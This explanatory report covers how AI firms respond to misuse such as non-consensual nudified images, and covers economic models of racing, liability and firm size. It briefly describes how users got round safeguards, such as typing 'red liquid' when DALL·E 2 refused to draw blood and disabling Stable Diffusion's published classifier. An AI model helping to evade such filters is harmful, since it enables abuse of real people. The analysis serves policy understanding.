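# Competition among AI developers and whether smaller or less careful firms respond to misuse

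## What responding to misuse involves and what is in dispute

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or video on request. Most people use them for ordinary purposes, but some use them to make sexual images of real people without their consent, clone voices to commit fraud, or seek help planning violence. AI companies rely on safeguards to prevent such misuse, or at least to notice and stop it. A company may train its model to refuse certain requests. It may also filter what users type and what the model returns, close accounts and call the police.

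No set of safeguards catches everything, so much depends on what a company does after it learns that people are misusing its product. Some companies stop the misuse within days, some take months, and some do little. Observers disagree about why responses differ. Many blame competition, which they say puts any firm that slows down to be careful at a disadvantage. Others point to small firms with few staff and little reputation to lose. Some take the gloomier view that the conduct of careful firms hardly matters as long as one careless firm keeps operating.

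### The path of one image

Nudification is the use of AI to make a clothed photograph of a real person appear nude or sexualised. For example, a man might use a photograph from a colleague's social media page to create a nude picture of her. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent.

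He might begin with a mainstream chatbot. The developer, the firm that trained the model, has several chances to stop him. Advanced Television's *Research* summarises the main ones listed by Ofcom, the British communications regulator: a developer can remove harmful material from the training data, filter prompts, block harmful outputs, and have testers attack the model to find weak points ("red teaming"). Often a different company, the deployer, has built the chatbot on the developer's model. The deployer can add its own filters and close the man's account. The developer then depends on the deployer to pass on complaints, and this reporting is weak. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, found that no developer imposed all the safety requirements the Center recommends for such products, and it named reporting by end users as one of four gaps to close immediately.

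If the chatbot refuses, the man can turn to a nudifier, a website or app made only for this purpose. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) reports over 200 of these services, all built on openly available models and usable within minutes by people with no technical skill. The operator of a nudifier is also a deployer, but it sells misuse, so nobody can expect it to respond. Anyone who wants to stop the man at this point has to go to the companies the operator needs.

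Many companies that did not make an AI model can still act as gatekeepers, because they can cut a product off from its users or its income. Sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai host models for download, including almost 35,000 variants adapted for deepfakes, most of them sexual, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Cloud companies rent out the computers, other firms supply the web address and the login service, and payment companies collect the money, in a trade worth an estimated $36 million. App stores and search engines bring in customers.

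Once the man posts the picture, a social platform can delete it and ban him, if it has rules against such images and enforces them. The police can look for him, though Bengio and colleagues note that tracing such content to its creator is hard. The colleague may be the last to find out, and in Britain she could then call the Revenge Porn Helpline, run by the charity SWGfL. *Deepfake Defences 2* explains that the helpline supports adults harmed by synthetic sexual images. Of everyone along this path, the platforms at the end face the most regulation in Britain, yet Ofcom, quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), thinks it will be "challenging to make inroads into tackling deepfakes without intervening upstream".

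### The steps of a response

A full response has six steps. The table's last column covers models that users download and run on their own computers.

| Step | What the firm does | What it costs | On a downloaded copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Scans requests and outputs, reads complaints and press reports | Software, staff, some of the users' privacy | The developer sees nothing until an image surfaces elsewhere |
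| Confirm | Has a person check the flagged case | Reviewers' time, often on disturbing material | Possible only for images that surface |
| Limit | Closes accounts, blocks a type of request, switches off a feature | Lost customers, refusals of harmless requests | Impossible |
| Fix | Changes the model or the filter, then tests the change | Engineers, computing, delay to other work | Works for new versions only |
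| Help victims | Answers them, preserves evidence, helps to get images removed | Staff who bring in no revenue | Possible in part |
| Report | Passes the case to the police or another authority | Legal staff, record-keeping | The developer has no account records to pass on |

Early figures for DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI previewed in 2022, give an idea of the labour in the first few steps. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had made over 3 million images, that OpenAI's system had flagged less than 0.05% of those downloaded or shared, and that human reviewers had confirmed about 30% of the flags as violations and closed the accounts. If users had downloaded or shared every image, that would be at most about 1,500 flags and 450 violations. Reviewers did not confirm about 70% of the flags, so a firm that saved money by banning people on a flag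 alone would have banned mostly users whom a reviewer would have cleared. These early users were trusted testers. By September 2022 the public was making 2 million images a day, which would produce up to 1,000 flags daily at the same rate.

Limiting a misuse is also easier than fixing its cause. Michigan Public's *Surreal or too real?* (2022) reported that when DALL·E 2 refused to draw blood, users typed "red liquid" instead. A firm can block a word in an afternoon, but it needs longer to build a filter that recognises the picture whatever the wording. Response time should therefore be measured from the first public or reported evidence of a misuse until the firm has a measure that works when tested, rather than until it announces one.

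### Models that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, while others publish them, making the model open-weight. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the start-up Stability AI released in 2022, had weights of only 4.2 gigabytes and ran on cheap home hardware, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

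A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Bengio and colleagues note that a firm serving a closed model can change it for every user at once, whereas an open-weight developer cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt an update. Stability AI ran into this problem within months of releasing Stable Diffusion. Version 2.0 removed the ability to make explicit images, and Artnet News predicted that other people would soon release versions without the restriction. Such versions were hardly necessary, because people who already had the older version did not have to delete it.

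The developer's remaining options are mostly before release. The most promising is to keep harmful material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. After release, hosting sites can still take down harmful variants, which may keep casual users from getting them, though determined users will find another copy.

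Open release is not careless in itself. It lets researchers and firms without hundreds of millions of dollars study and adapt a strong model, and lets people keep sensitive data on their own machines. When an open-weight developer responds slowly to misuse, the reason may be limited ability as much as unwillingness.

### Who bears the harm

The colleague in the photograph has bought nothing from any of these companies and probably owns no shares in them. Economists call harm to such an outsider an externality. Bengio and colleagues use this case as their example of a market failure, because the victims of intimate images suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the developer's production costs.

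A firm that weighs only its own losses will add safeguards until the last dollar spent saves it one dollar. If it bears a tenth of the harm from misuse, through lost customers or lawsuits, it will stop when one more dollar would still prevent ten dollars of harm. A monopolist would also spend too little for this reason, so not every weak response results from competition.

Other industries have found ways to make companies bear the costs of harm they cause. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) compare AI firms with drug makers, which compete hard but face approval before sale, heavy liability, and doctors and patients who prefer proven products. They argue that AI firms face little of this. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious. They say that contract, tort and criminal law already apply to AI companies, but that a victim may struggle to trace her injury to a particular design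 choice when the developer, deployer and user all contributed to it.

### Where the worry came from

The present dispute took shape in 2022 around image generators. OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to about 200 people that spring, then to as many as 1,000 more each week. It did not release the weights, banned depictions of real people and threatened to close abusers' accounts. Google and Meta had similar systems but said they were not ready for the public, according to Automation Alley's *AI can now create any image in seconds, bringing wonder and danger*.

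On 22 August Stability AI took the opposite course and let anyone download Stable Diffusion. Its announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, described a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a safety classifier that was on by default but whose settings users could change. Pornography made with the model, some of it depicting real people, soon appeared on the message board 4chan. A month after the release Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California, asked the National Security Advisor and the White House science office for action, including export controls, in a letter archived by Vote Smart. Her accusation that Stability AI had taken no discernible steps against misuse before release was too strong, given the classifier, but she also observed that anyone could get round it using the published code. Citing reports that the company was raising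 money, she argued that firms should not "benefit from their carelessness". In October the Foundation for American Innovation replied in defence of open models with *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022).

OpenAI, meanwhile, was loosening its own rules. News broke on 20 September that users could upload and edit photographs of real faces, which the company had blocked to prevent deepfakes (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces*, 2022). About a week later, and some five weeks after Stable Diffusion appeared, OpenAI dropped its waiting list. One can read this as a careful firm giving way because a rival was offering a similar product for free. The company's explanation, in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), was that it had built stronger filters and better detection. The dates fit both accounts, as well as a third in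 which OpenAI was continuing an expansion it had begun in the spring.

By the following year, talk of an AI "arms race" was common. Barrett and Hendrix (2023) report in *Safeguarding AI* that Microsoft estimated each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year in advertising revenue.

### Three claims

The worry combines three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

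One claim is that competition lowers safety effort, meaning the money, staff, computing and delay that a firm accepts to reduce harm. In the worst case, firms race to the bottom, each cutting its effort because rivals do or may, although all would prefer that none did. Economists have built models with results of this kind, including one described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, in which each firm shifts resources from safety to speed as more firms enter. Real-world evidence for the claim would be a firm that cut its testing or delayed a fix because a rival had moved, preferably with internal documents that give the reason. Firms that kept their standards under the same pressure, or won customers by them, would count against it. However, much of the argument concerns delay before release, whereas firms respond to misuse when the product is already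 on sale. Switching off a popular feature may then drive customers away, but quickly repairing a filter may not set a firm back against its rivals at all, so proof that firms rush their launches would not prove that they neglect misuse afterwards.

The claim that smaller firms respond less is usually worded too loosely, because a small firm is not necessarily a careless one. A smaller firm has far less revenue and staff than the largest developers, while a less careful firm, of whatever size, has weaker safeguards or responses than its peers. OpenAI and Stability AI were both young companies in 2022 but made opposite choices. Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, gave vetted researchers its LLaMA language model in February 2023, and Barrett and Hendrix recount that somebody leaked it on 4chan within days. The later scandal over sexualised images from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's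 xAI, also involved a developer with billions of dollars behind it. A rich firm may also know about a harm and fail to act. Grey and Segerie call this failure indifference and illustrate it with well-staffed companies, namely Ford and tobacco companies.

A fair test would compare how quickly firms of different sizes respond to the same kind of misuse, treating open-weight and hosted models separately. Size would look like the better predictor if small firms were consistently slower, but if there were fast and slow firms at every size, something else would have to explain carelessness. The record is likely to mislead, though, because journalists and researchers mostly examine famous products. If nobody reports misuse of a small firm's models, there is no response time to measure, and the firm's failures are left out of the comparison.

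Finally, Grey and Segerie argue that strong measures at one company give limited protection if bad actors can use a competitor's vulnerable system. How much displacement occurs, meaning how many would-be misusers move from a firm that blocks them to one that does not, is an empirical question. A chatbot's refusal to make an image achieves nothing for the victim if everyone it refuses makes the same image elsewhere, but it achieves a great deal if half of them give up, even when a nudifier is easy to find online.

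*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on 4chan, found that users there relied mainly on two families of open models, Stable Diffusion and Wan, neither of which has effective protections. This is consistent with displacement, in which people refused by one tool move to a less protected one. But people who gather on 4chan to make such images are among the most determined, and a study of the board misses those who lost interest after being refused elsewhere. Settling the question would require counting harmful images across all tools before and after a large provider closed its own.

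## Economic models of competition and safety effort

To study whether competition lowers safety effort, economists model what each firm wants and can do, then calculate what happens when every firm does the best it can for itself. These models can show what would have to be true for competition to make firms cut corners, though they can't show whether any real firm has done so. Models from 2025 and 2026 give conflicting answers, but most of the conflict comes from assumptions that can be compared with the facts about misuse.

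The usual starting point is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, describes it as a model in which several teams compete to be the first to build an artificial intelligence. Precautions lower a team's chance of being first, and whether a catastrophe follows depends on how careful the winning team was. Later models keep this trade-off but change other assumptions.

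### A race worked by hand

The following example is an illustration. It is simpler than any of the published models, and its numbers do not describe real firms.

Each of n firms has a budget of 1. It spends x on speed and the remaining 1 − x on safety. Its chance of winning the market is its own speed divided by the speed of all the firms together, so a firm that spends twice as much on speed as its only rival wins two times in three. The winner collects a prize worth 1, but only if its product is safe, which has probability 1 − x. If a firm's rivals spend S on speed between them, the firm can expect to gain

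x(1 − x) / (x + S).

A little more speed improves the firm's chance of winning and reduces the chance that its product is safe. The best choice is where the two effects balance. Differentiating the expression and setting the result to zero gives

(1 − 2x)(x + S) = x(1 − x).

The firms are all alike, so we can look for an outcome in which they all choose the same x. The rivals then spend S = (n − 1)x, and x + S is simply nx. Putting this in and dividing both sides by x leaves n(1 − 2x) = 1 − x, and therefore

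x = (n − 1) / (2n − 1).

At this point no firm can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Since every firm spends x on speed, x is also the chance that the winner's product is unsafe. This chance is 33% with two firms, 44% with five and 47% with ten, and it never reaches 50%. Most of the increase comes from the first rival, because a firm with no rivals would win at any speed and so would spend almost everything on safety.

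Suppose that two firms have agreed to spend only 0.10 of their budgets on speed, so that each can expect to gain 0.45. If one firm breaks the agreement, its best choice is to spend 0.23, which raises its expected gain to 0.54 and cuts the other firm's to 0.27. The other firm's best reply is 0.30, and the first firm's best reply to that is 0.33. Both firms then settle at 0.33, where each expects to gain 0.33, less than the 0.45 it would have expected under the agreement. This is a race to the bottom, although each firm still spends two thirds of its budget on safety.

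The result depends on who pays when a product turns out to be unsafe, whether buyers can see how safe it is, and how much speed matters for winning. The table varies one of these factors at a time. The percentages show each firm's spending on speed, which is also the chance that the winner's product is unsafe.

| Assumption | 2 firms | 5 firms | 10 firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example: an unsafe winner loses the whole prize | 33% | 44% | 47% |
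| An unsafe winner loses only half the prize | 67% | 89% | 95% |
| Buyers see safety and care about it as much as speed | 25% | 31% | 32% |
| Speed matters less: doubling it raises a firm's odds by 41%, not 100% | 20% | 29% | 31% |

More firms means less safety in every row of the table, but the number of firms matters less than how much the winner loses if its product is unsafe. Going from two firms to ten raises the danger from 33% to 47%, while halving the winner's loss with two firms raises it to 67%. If an unsafe product makes the winner lose a share c of the prize, the formula for the danger becomes (n − 1) / (c(2n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1. Two firms that each stand to lose a third of the prize or less will therefore spend nothing on safety.

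The example overstates how careful a monopolist would be. Its single firm spends money on safety even when an unsafe product would cost it almost nothing, because it has no other use for the money, whereas a real monopolist could keep it as profit.

### More rivals in a race to advanced AI

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which slows it down. In the model, the potential harm is far greater than in the example above, because an unsafe AGI is a disaster for every firm, whether it won, lost or never took part.

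They find that dividing the same industry resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. They also find that a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, it races even though it expects to lose by reaching AGI. Dziuda told UChicago News that this happens because a disaster would hit a firm even if it had left the market, so it may as well stay and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same point about two racers. A loss that both suffer regardless of who caused it cancels out when either one compares racing with waiting, so even a much larger disaster would not slow them down.

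More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, more resources may also make AGI safer, because each firm can afford to work on both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, which implies that scarce resources are part of the problem.

Polborn had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of firms in a 2025 model he developed alone. In that model, every firm ends up with a product, and the least careful firm determines the risk for all of them. The worst case is two rivals. Adding more makes the firms more cautious, because a little extra recklessness rarely changes who wins when there are many rivals, while a catastrophe would harm each firm as much as before.

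In Polborn's formula, the temptation to loosen restrictions is proportional to (N − 1) / (N(N + π)), where N is the number of firms and π is the value of winning divided by the harm the catastrophe would do to the firm. Two is the worst number of firms only if π is below 1, meaning that a firm would rather lose the contest safely than take a 50-50 gamble between victory and catastrophe. If the value of winning is ten times the harm, the worst number is four. If the harm is negligible compared with the value of winning, every additional firm increases the temptation, as in the worked example. The two papers therefore disagree less than their summaries suggest, because whether more rivals increase the danger depends on how much the catastrophe would harm the firms themselves.

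A racing firm takes too much risk because it wants to beat its rivals and because it ignores the part of the harm that falls on them. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model follows three labs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes, based on an outside scenario, that racing labs would get there in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the model, a common rule that served the labs' joint interest would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

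The risk is 12% with the shared harm but no contest, and 33% with the contest but no shared harm. With both, it rises to the full 75%, because a lab that counts only a third of the harm it causes needs a much smaller prize to tempt it. Gan therefore attributes 91% of the problem to the contest if the contest is removed first and 39% if the shared harm is removed first, with an average of 65%. None of these figures is a measurement, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed.

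Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that one careful firm can slow its rivals if it commits itself in a way they believe. The worked example gives a similar result when the firm is only slightly more careful than its rival. If it could bind itself to spend 0.28 on speed instead of 0.33, its rival would drop to 0.32. Both would gain, the careful firm by about 1% and its rival by about 9%. But if the careful firm went down to 0.10, it would end up worse off, as the broken agreement showed.

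Gan is less hopeful about unilateral restraint. When labs are nearly even in the race, rivals slow down in response to one lab's restraint only if the prize is large compared with what each lab would keep without winning. The prize must be more than three times that amount with three labs, and more than fifteen times with five. Otherwise the rivals speed up. Unilateral restraint is therefore more promising in a market with two leaders than in a crowded one, but in either case Gan finds that it achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab.

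### Releasing early, or waiting for a rival's mistake

The models so far concern how fast firms develop AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) looks at when firms release it, which is closer to the decisions companies had to make about image generators in 2022.

Choi and colleagues model two firms that each have a product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product immediately, or spend one period testing it in private and then decide. A safe product earns a firm 1 per period if it has the market to itself. An unsafe product costs the firm L in legal liability and costs society D, which is at least as large as L. Release reveals whether a product is safe, and a firm withdraws one that proves unsafe. If one firm releases first and its product is safe, it keeps more than half the market after the other arrives. They justify this head start by the data that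 early users provide and by the trouble of switching to another product.

An example with invented numbers illustrates their formulas. Each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, liability is 4.5, and the two products share the same flaws. Private tests catch every flaw, and both periods count equally. If both firms wait, each can expect 0.40. If both release immediately, each can expect 0.35, because they risk the liability. Now suppose the first to release keeps 70% of the market. A firm that releases alone can expect 0.46 and leaves its rival with 0.24. Each firm therefore does better by releasing immediately, whatever the other does, and both end up with 0.35.

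If the first firm keeps only 60% of the market, each firm wants to release early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. This race is fragile, because both firms would wait if each were confident that the other would. At 55%, neither firm wants to release early at all. In this example, changing the first firm's market share by fifteen percentage points is enough to start or prevent a race, so the presence of a competitor does not by itself cause one.

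Competition can also make firms too slow. When private tests are poor and the products have similar flaws, a firm may learn more from its rival's release than from its own testing. Each firm then wants the other to release first, so fewer products come out early than would maximise their combined profit. As the chance of an unsafe product rises, firms go from rushing to waiting too long, and eventually neither would release early even if they cooperated.

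"Too slow" here means slower than would be best for the firms' profits. Choi and colleagues find that when the possible harm to society is large, the public usually does best if both firms wait. A company that holds back an image generator until it has seen a competitor's scandal may be acting from self-interest, but the delay still reduces the risk to the public.

### Safety as a way to win business

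Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more encouraging result by looking at deployers. Tsoy considers one developer, the "upstream provider", that sells model access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose AI chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Such accidents result in fines or a damaged reputation for the agency, and their number grows as it does more business. The agency can reduce them by paying for additional safety training.

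An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs per customer, so it can sell more and take business from the others. This gives competing agencies a reason to spend on safety that a cartel lacks, because business that moves between a cartel's members adds nothing to their joint profit. In Tsoy's equations, the ratio of a competing agency's incentive to spend on safety to the cartel's is (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ), where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With γ at 0.5, the ratio is 1.3 for two agencies, 2.3 for five and 4 for ten.

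Each agency's own incentive to spend on safety falls as competitors arrive. With γ still at 0.5, it falls by about a third between two agencies and five, and by more than half between two and ten. Each agency has fewer customers, so it gains less from making each customer's visit safer. The cartel's incentive falls faster. Tsoy has therefore shown that rivals spend more on safety than they would if they colluded, but adding deployers would not make each one spend more.

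The developer, by contrast, pays nothing in Tsoy's main model when a chatbot causes an accident. It still has a reason to make its AI model safer, because the agencies will pay more for access, and each additional agency is another customer for the same improvement. But it must bargain with each agency separately and receives only part of what the improvement is worth to them. It may therefore spend less on safety than would be best for the industry as a whole, even though the agencies would together be willing to pay for more. Tsoy also finds that the developer spends more on safety if it charges a flat subscription than if it charges by use. A legal minimum raises spending in Tsoy's model, but a weak minimum can backfire in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues.

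*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI firms generally. For many types of accident, safety is hard to distinguish from product quality, so fierce competition should lead firms to invest heavily in it. A chatbot that invents facts is unsafe and annoying, so its maker would want to fix it even without a regulator. But according to the paper, firms neglect research into rare catastrophes, where customers give them no such incentive.

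These results can all be correct because the models make different assumptions. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume a prize for arriving first and a disaster that hits every firm, and their model produces a race. Choi and colleagues let firms learn from tests and from each other, so the result depends on the size of the head start. In Tsoy's model, no firm gains by being early, and the firm that has the accident bears the loss.

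### Why racing firms may ask for rules

Firms in a race have a selfish reason to want a rule that binds them all. In the worked example with two firms, limiting spending on speed to 0.10 would raise each firm's expected gain by 35%, from 0.33 to 0.45. With ten firms, the increase would be 71%, because a larger race wastes more of the prize. But no firm could adopt the limit alone without putting itself at a disadvantage, and each would gain by breaking it if nobody checked.

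Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that the model offers a new way to understand public calls for AI regulation. In the model, a firm races because the others are racing, and it supports a common rule because the rule would let it stop. This would make it sensible for executives to warn of disaster while spending billions to build the technology, even though doing both can seem hypocritical.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. They also report that critics suspect government intervention would mainly protect the leading firms. The models cannot settle this, because a rule that ended a wasteful race would raise those firms'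 profits, and so would a rule that kept newcomers out. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include consolidation, meaning fewer firms, among the policies that can help. The details of a proposal are better evidence of its purpose than large firms' support for it. For example, a limit on the leaders' own speed requires a sacrifice from them that an expensive licence for everyone does not.

Fudenberg and Koh also ask whether firms could hold back without a rule. In their model, two firms watch each other's progress while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is high enough, the firms may restrain themselves, because each knows that pushing ahead could ruin it too. When the risk is low, they race. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects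 the other to do. Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can then build a lead before its rival reacts.

A rule's effect also depends on its terms. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it includes safety controls and audits but no penalties or limit on speed. In Gan's model such an agreement can make AI safer but does not stop the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. Even if every lab had to raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75% to 54%. The labs would divert computing from their customers to race faster.

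### What carries over to misuse

Most of these models describe a disaster that would destroy the firms along with everyone else, but misuse mostly harms outsiders, which removes a main reason for firms to be careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because they fear for their own profits. A developer seldom has to fear that one user's victim will put it out of business, so even misuse that badly harms its victims resembles the model's low-risk case, in which firms race. The payments that make travel agencies careful in Tsoy's model are also smaller for misuse, because a victim may not know which company to complain to, while an agency's customers can complain to it about bad advice.

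In the Choi model's numerical example above, liability was 4.5 and immediate release had a negative expected profit in its first period. If the firm bears only a tenth of that liability, 0.45, because most victims never sue, the expected first-period profit rises to 0.71. Two competing firms will then release early, but so will a monopolist or two cooperating firms, so competition is no longer the reason for early release. Choi and colleagues calculate that private and public interests coincide when liability equals the harm to society divided by one plus the ratio of the consumers' benefit to the firm's profit. If consumers gain as much from a safe product as the firm does, the firm should pay for half the harm, far more than a tenth.

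Firms also have less reason to ask for a common rule. If the winner loses only a tenth of the prize when its product is unsafe, the rule that raised two firms' gains by 35% in the worked example raises them by 10%. An industry might sincerely campaign for a treaty on superintelligence but show little interest in rules about nudification, because the treaty would protect its members while the nudification rules would mostly protect other people.

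The argument that safety is part of quality is much weaker for misuse than for accidents, because the danger comes from some of the buyers. A travel agency can win customers by improving its chatbot's advice, but a man who wants a nude picture of his colleague prefers the product with the weakest safeguards. Ordinary customers may not know how often a product makes such pictures, but they do notice when an overcautious filter rejects a harmless request. Competition can therefore reward weaker safeguards, although a company that sells to schools or employers who dread a scandal may still win business by being careful.

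The advantage of being first applies to some decisions about misuse. A firm that releases an image generator before its filters are ready may gain users and data that it would otherwise lose, as in the Choi model. But repairing a filter after release should delay a firm very little. In Gan's calibration, arriving a month later lowers a lab's odds against a given rival by about 7%, and arriving a week later lowers them by less than 2%. Those figures come from a scenario about advanced AI, and a small team repairing a filter would not delay the whole lab by even a week. The race to AGI is therefore a weak excuse for leaving a known misuse unaddressed for months.

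Switching off a popular feature is different, since annoyed customers may leave for a rival. Choi and colleagues do not model this choice, because they assume that a firm withdraws an unsafe product as soon as it learns the product is unsafe. That assumption is reasonable when an unsafe product only loses money. But a product that some people misuse still brings in subscriptions, including from the people who misuse it, so its owner may prefer to keep selling it.

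A race to AGI has one winner, and in the worked example only the winner's safety counts. Image generators, however, can share a market, and any of them could produce a harmful image. If each firm's product is unsafe with the probability calculated earlier, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 56% with two firms, 95% with five and 99.8% with ten. Very little of that increase comes from firms cutting safety effort under pressure, since the chance would still be 98% if all ten firms were as careful as the original two.

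## Theory on firm size, displaced users and minimum standards

Most models of competition treat rival firms as identical, but AI firms range from some of the richest companies in the world to one person selling an app. Economists have good reasons to expect the smallest firms to respond less to misuse, but most of these reasons depend on factors only partly related to size, such as how much a firm could lose in court. The smallest firms also matter more than their few users suggest, because people blocked by other firms can move to them.

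### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

The threat of damages makes a firm treat other people's losses as its own, but only up to the amount it can pay. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if a court could order it to pay more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how being judgment-proof changes a firm's behaviour.

In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on care, and an accident happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. If an accident costs its victims L, the best x for society minimises x + p(x)L. A firm whose assets y are smaller than L cannot pay more than y, so it minimises x + p(x)y instead. It therefore takes too little care, and its level of care falls as its assets shrink.

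Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious misuse incident would cost its victims $50 million, and that a safeguard costing $1 million a year would cut the yearly chance of an incident from 10% to 2%. Expected harm would fall from $5 million a year to $1 million, a saving to society of four times the safeguard's cost. But a firm with $5 million in assets can lose only that amount, so the safeguard would save it just $0.4 million a year (8% of $5 million), and it would decline to buy it. A firm would need $12.5 million in assets to break even on the safeguard.

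This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any incident however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes the care the law expects pays nothing even if an incident happens. Shavell shows that negligence rules generally give judgment-proof firms a stronger incentive to take care for this reason. Here, buying the safeguard would save the firm 10% of its assets instead of 8%, and the break-even point would fall to $10 million, so the firm with $5 million would still decline.

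Responding to misuse, unlike preventing it, limits the harm from an incident that has already begun. Suppose an incident will cause $50 million of harm if the firm ignores it, but only $10 million if the firm spends $1 million on an immediate response. If the victims sue for all the harm, a firm with $5 million goes bankrupt either way and gains nothing by responding. Responding would leave the firm better off only if it had more than $11 million. Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* studies this kind of case, where care reduces the size of the harm, and finds that the best policy may be to bar judgment-proof parties from the activity.

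Poor firms could be more careful because money spent on care is money that victims can no longer claim, which makes care cheaper for a firm that expects to lose everything. In the safeguard example, this lowers the break-even point only slightly, from $12.5 million to $12.25 million. In theory the effect can lead to too much care, but *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this cannot happen when care reduces only the size of the harm, as responding to misuse does.

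A rich developer that expects to pay only a tenth of the harm, because most victims never sue, also gains just $0.4 million from the safeguard. Owners can also arrange to have little at stake. Che and Spier (2005), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, describe an entrepreneur who borrows from lenders entitled to be repaid before victims if the business fails. They find that this kind of debt gives the entrepreneur better incentives than some other ways of raising the same money, but the entrepreneur borrows too much of it.

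However, a start-up may have more to lose than its cash. If it has $5 million in cash, and a lawsuit would also take future profits worth $20 million, the safeguard saves it $2 million and is worth buying. The amount a firm stands to lose should therefore predict its behaviour better than its revenue or staff numbers.

### Making small firms bear the risk

One remedy is compulsory insurance. The firm with $5 million would not choose to buy $50 million of cover, because nine tenths of the premium would cover harm it could not have paid for anyway. If the law requires full cover and the insurer can see whether the firm has the safeguard, a premium that just covers the expected harm would be $1 million with the safeguard and $5 million without it. Spending $1 million on the safeguard would then save the firm $4 million in premiums, the same amount it saves society in expected harm.

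If an insurer cannot see whether a firm takes care, it charges the same premium either way. A fully insured firm then has no financial reason to take care, and Shavell finds that compulsory insurance can make matters worse. An insurer can fairly easily check whether a firm has installed a filter, but checking whether anyone reads complaints at the weekend is harder. Insurance may therefore improve safeguards more than it improves responses to misuse.

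The state could instead admit only firms with enough assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that this also keeps out some firms that ought to operate. With the safeguard in place, the firm in the example causes expected harm of $1 million a year. If its product brought benefits of $10 million a year, it ought to stay open, but a $50 million asset requirement would close it. In Shavell's model, the best requirement is always lower than the full harm.

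Shavell also finds that these requirements tend to do more harm than good when a firm's victims are its own customers. Customers who know about a danger will pay less for the product, which gives the firm a reason to reduce the danger. Most victims of misuse are not customers and lack this influence, so the case for requirements is stronger for misuse than for faulty products.

Courts can also hold a richer company liable for harm caused by a poorer one. Shavell's examples include a general contractor that is liable for a small subcontractor. This works best when the richer company can see how careful the other one is, since it will then insist on more care. A developer that sells model access to a small deployer might be in that position. Criminal law is a last resort against people who have no assets for victims to claim, because they may still fear prison.

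### Other costs and advantages of being small

Some safeguards cost about the same however many people use the product. If a filter and an engineer on call cost $1 million a year, a firm with 50,000 users pays $20 per user, while a firm with 100 million pays one cent. Other costs grow with use, such as the time reviewers spend on reports, so a small firm is at a greater disadvantage in building a system than in answering complaints.

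A firm with few users may also cause less harm, and if so, society should not want it to spend as much on safeguards. If the small firm's chance of an incident were 1% a year and the $1 million safeguard cut it to 0.2%, the safeguard would prevent only $0.4 million of expected harm, and the firm should look for a cheaper one. Weak safeguards at a small firm are therefore not always a sign of carelessness, although ignoring a complaint that would take an hour to deal with usually is.

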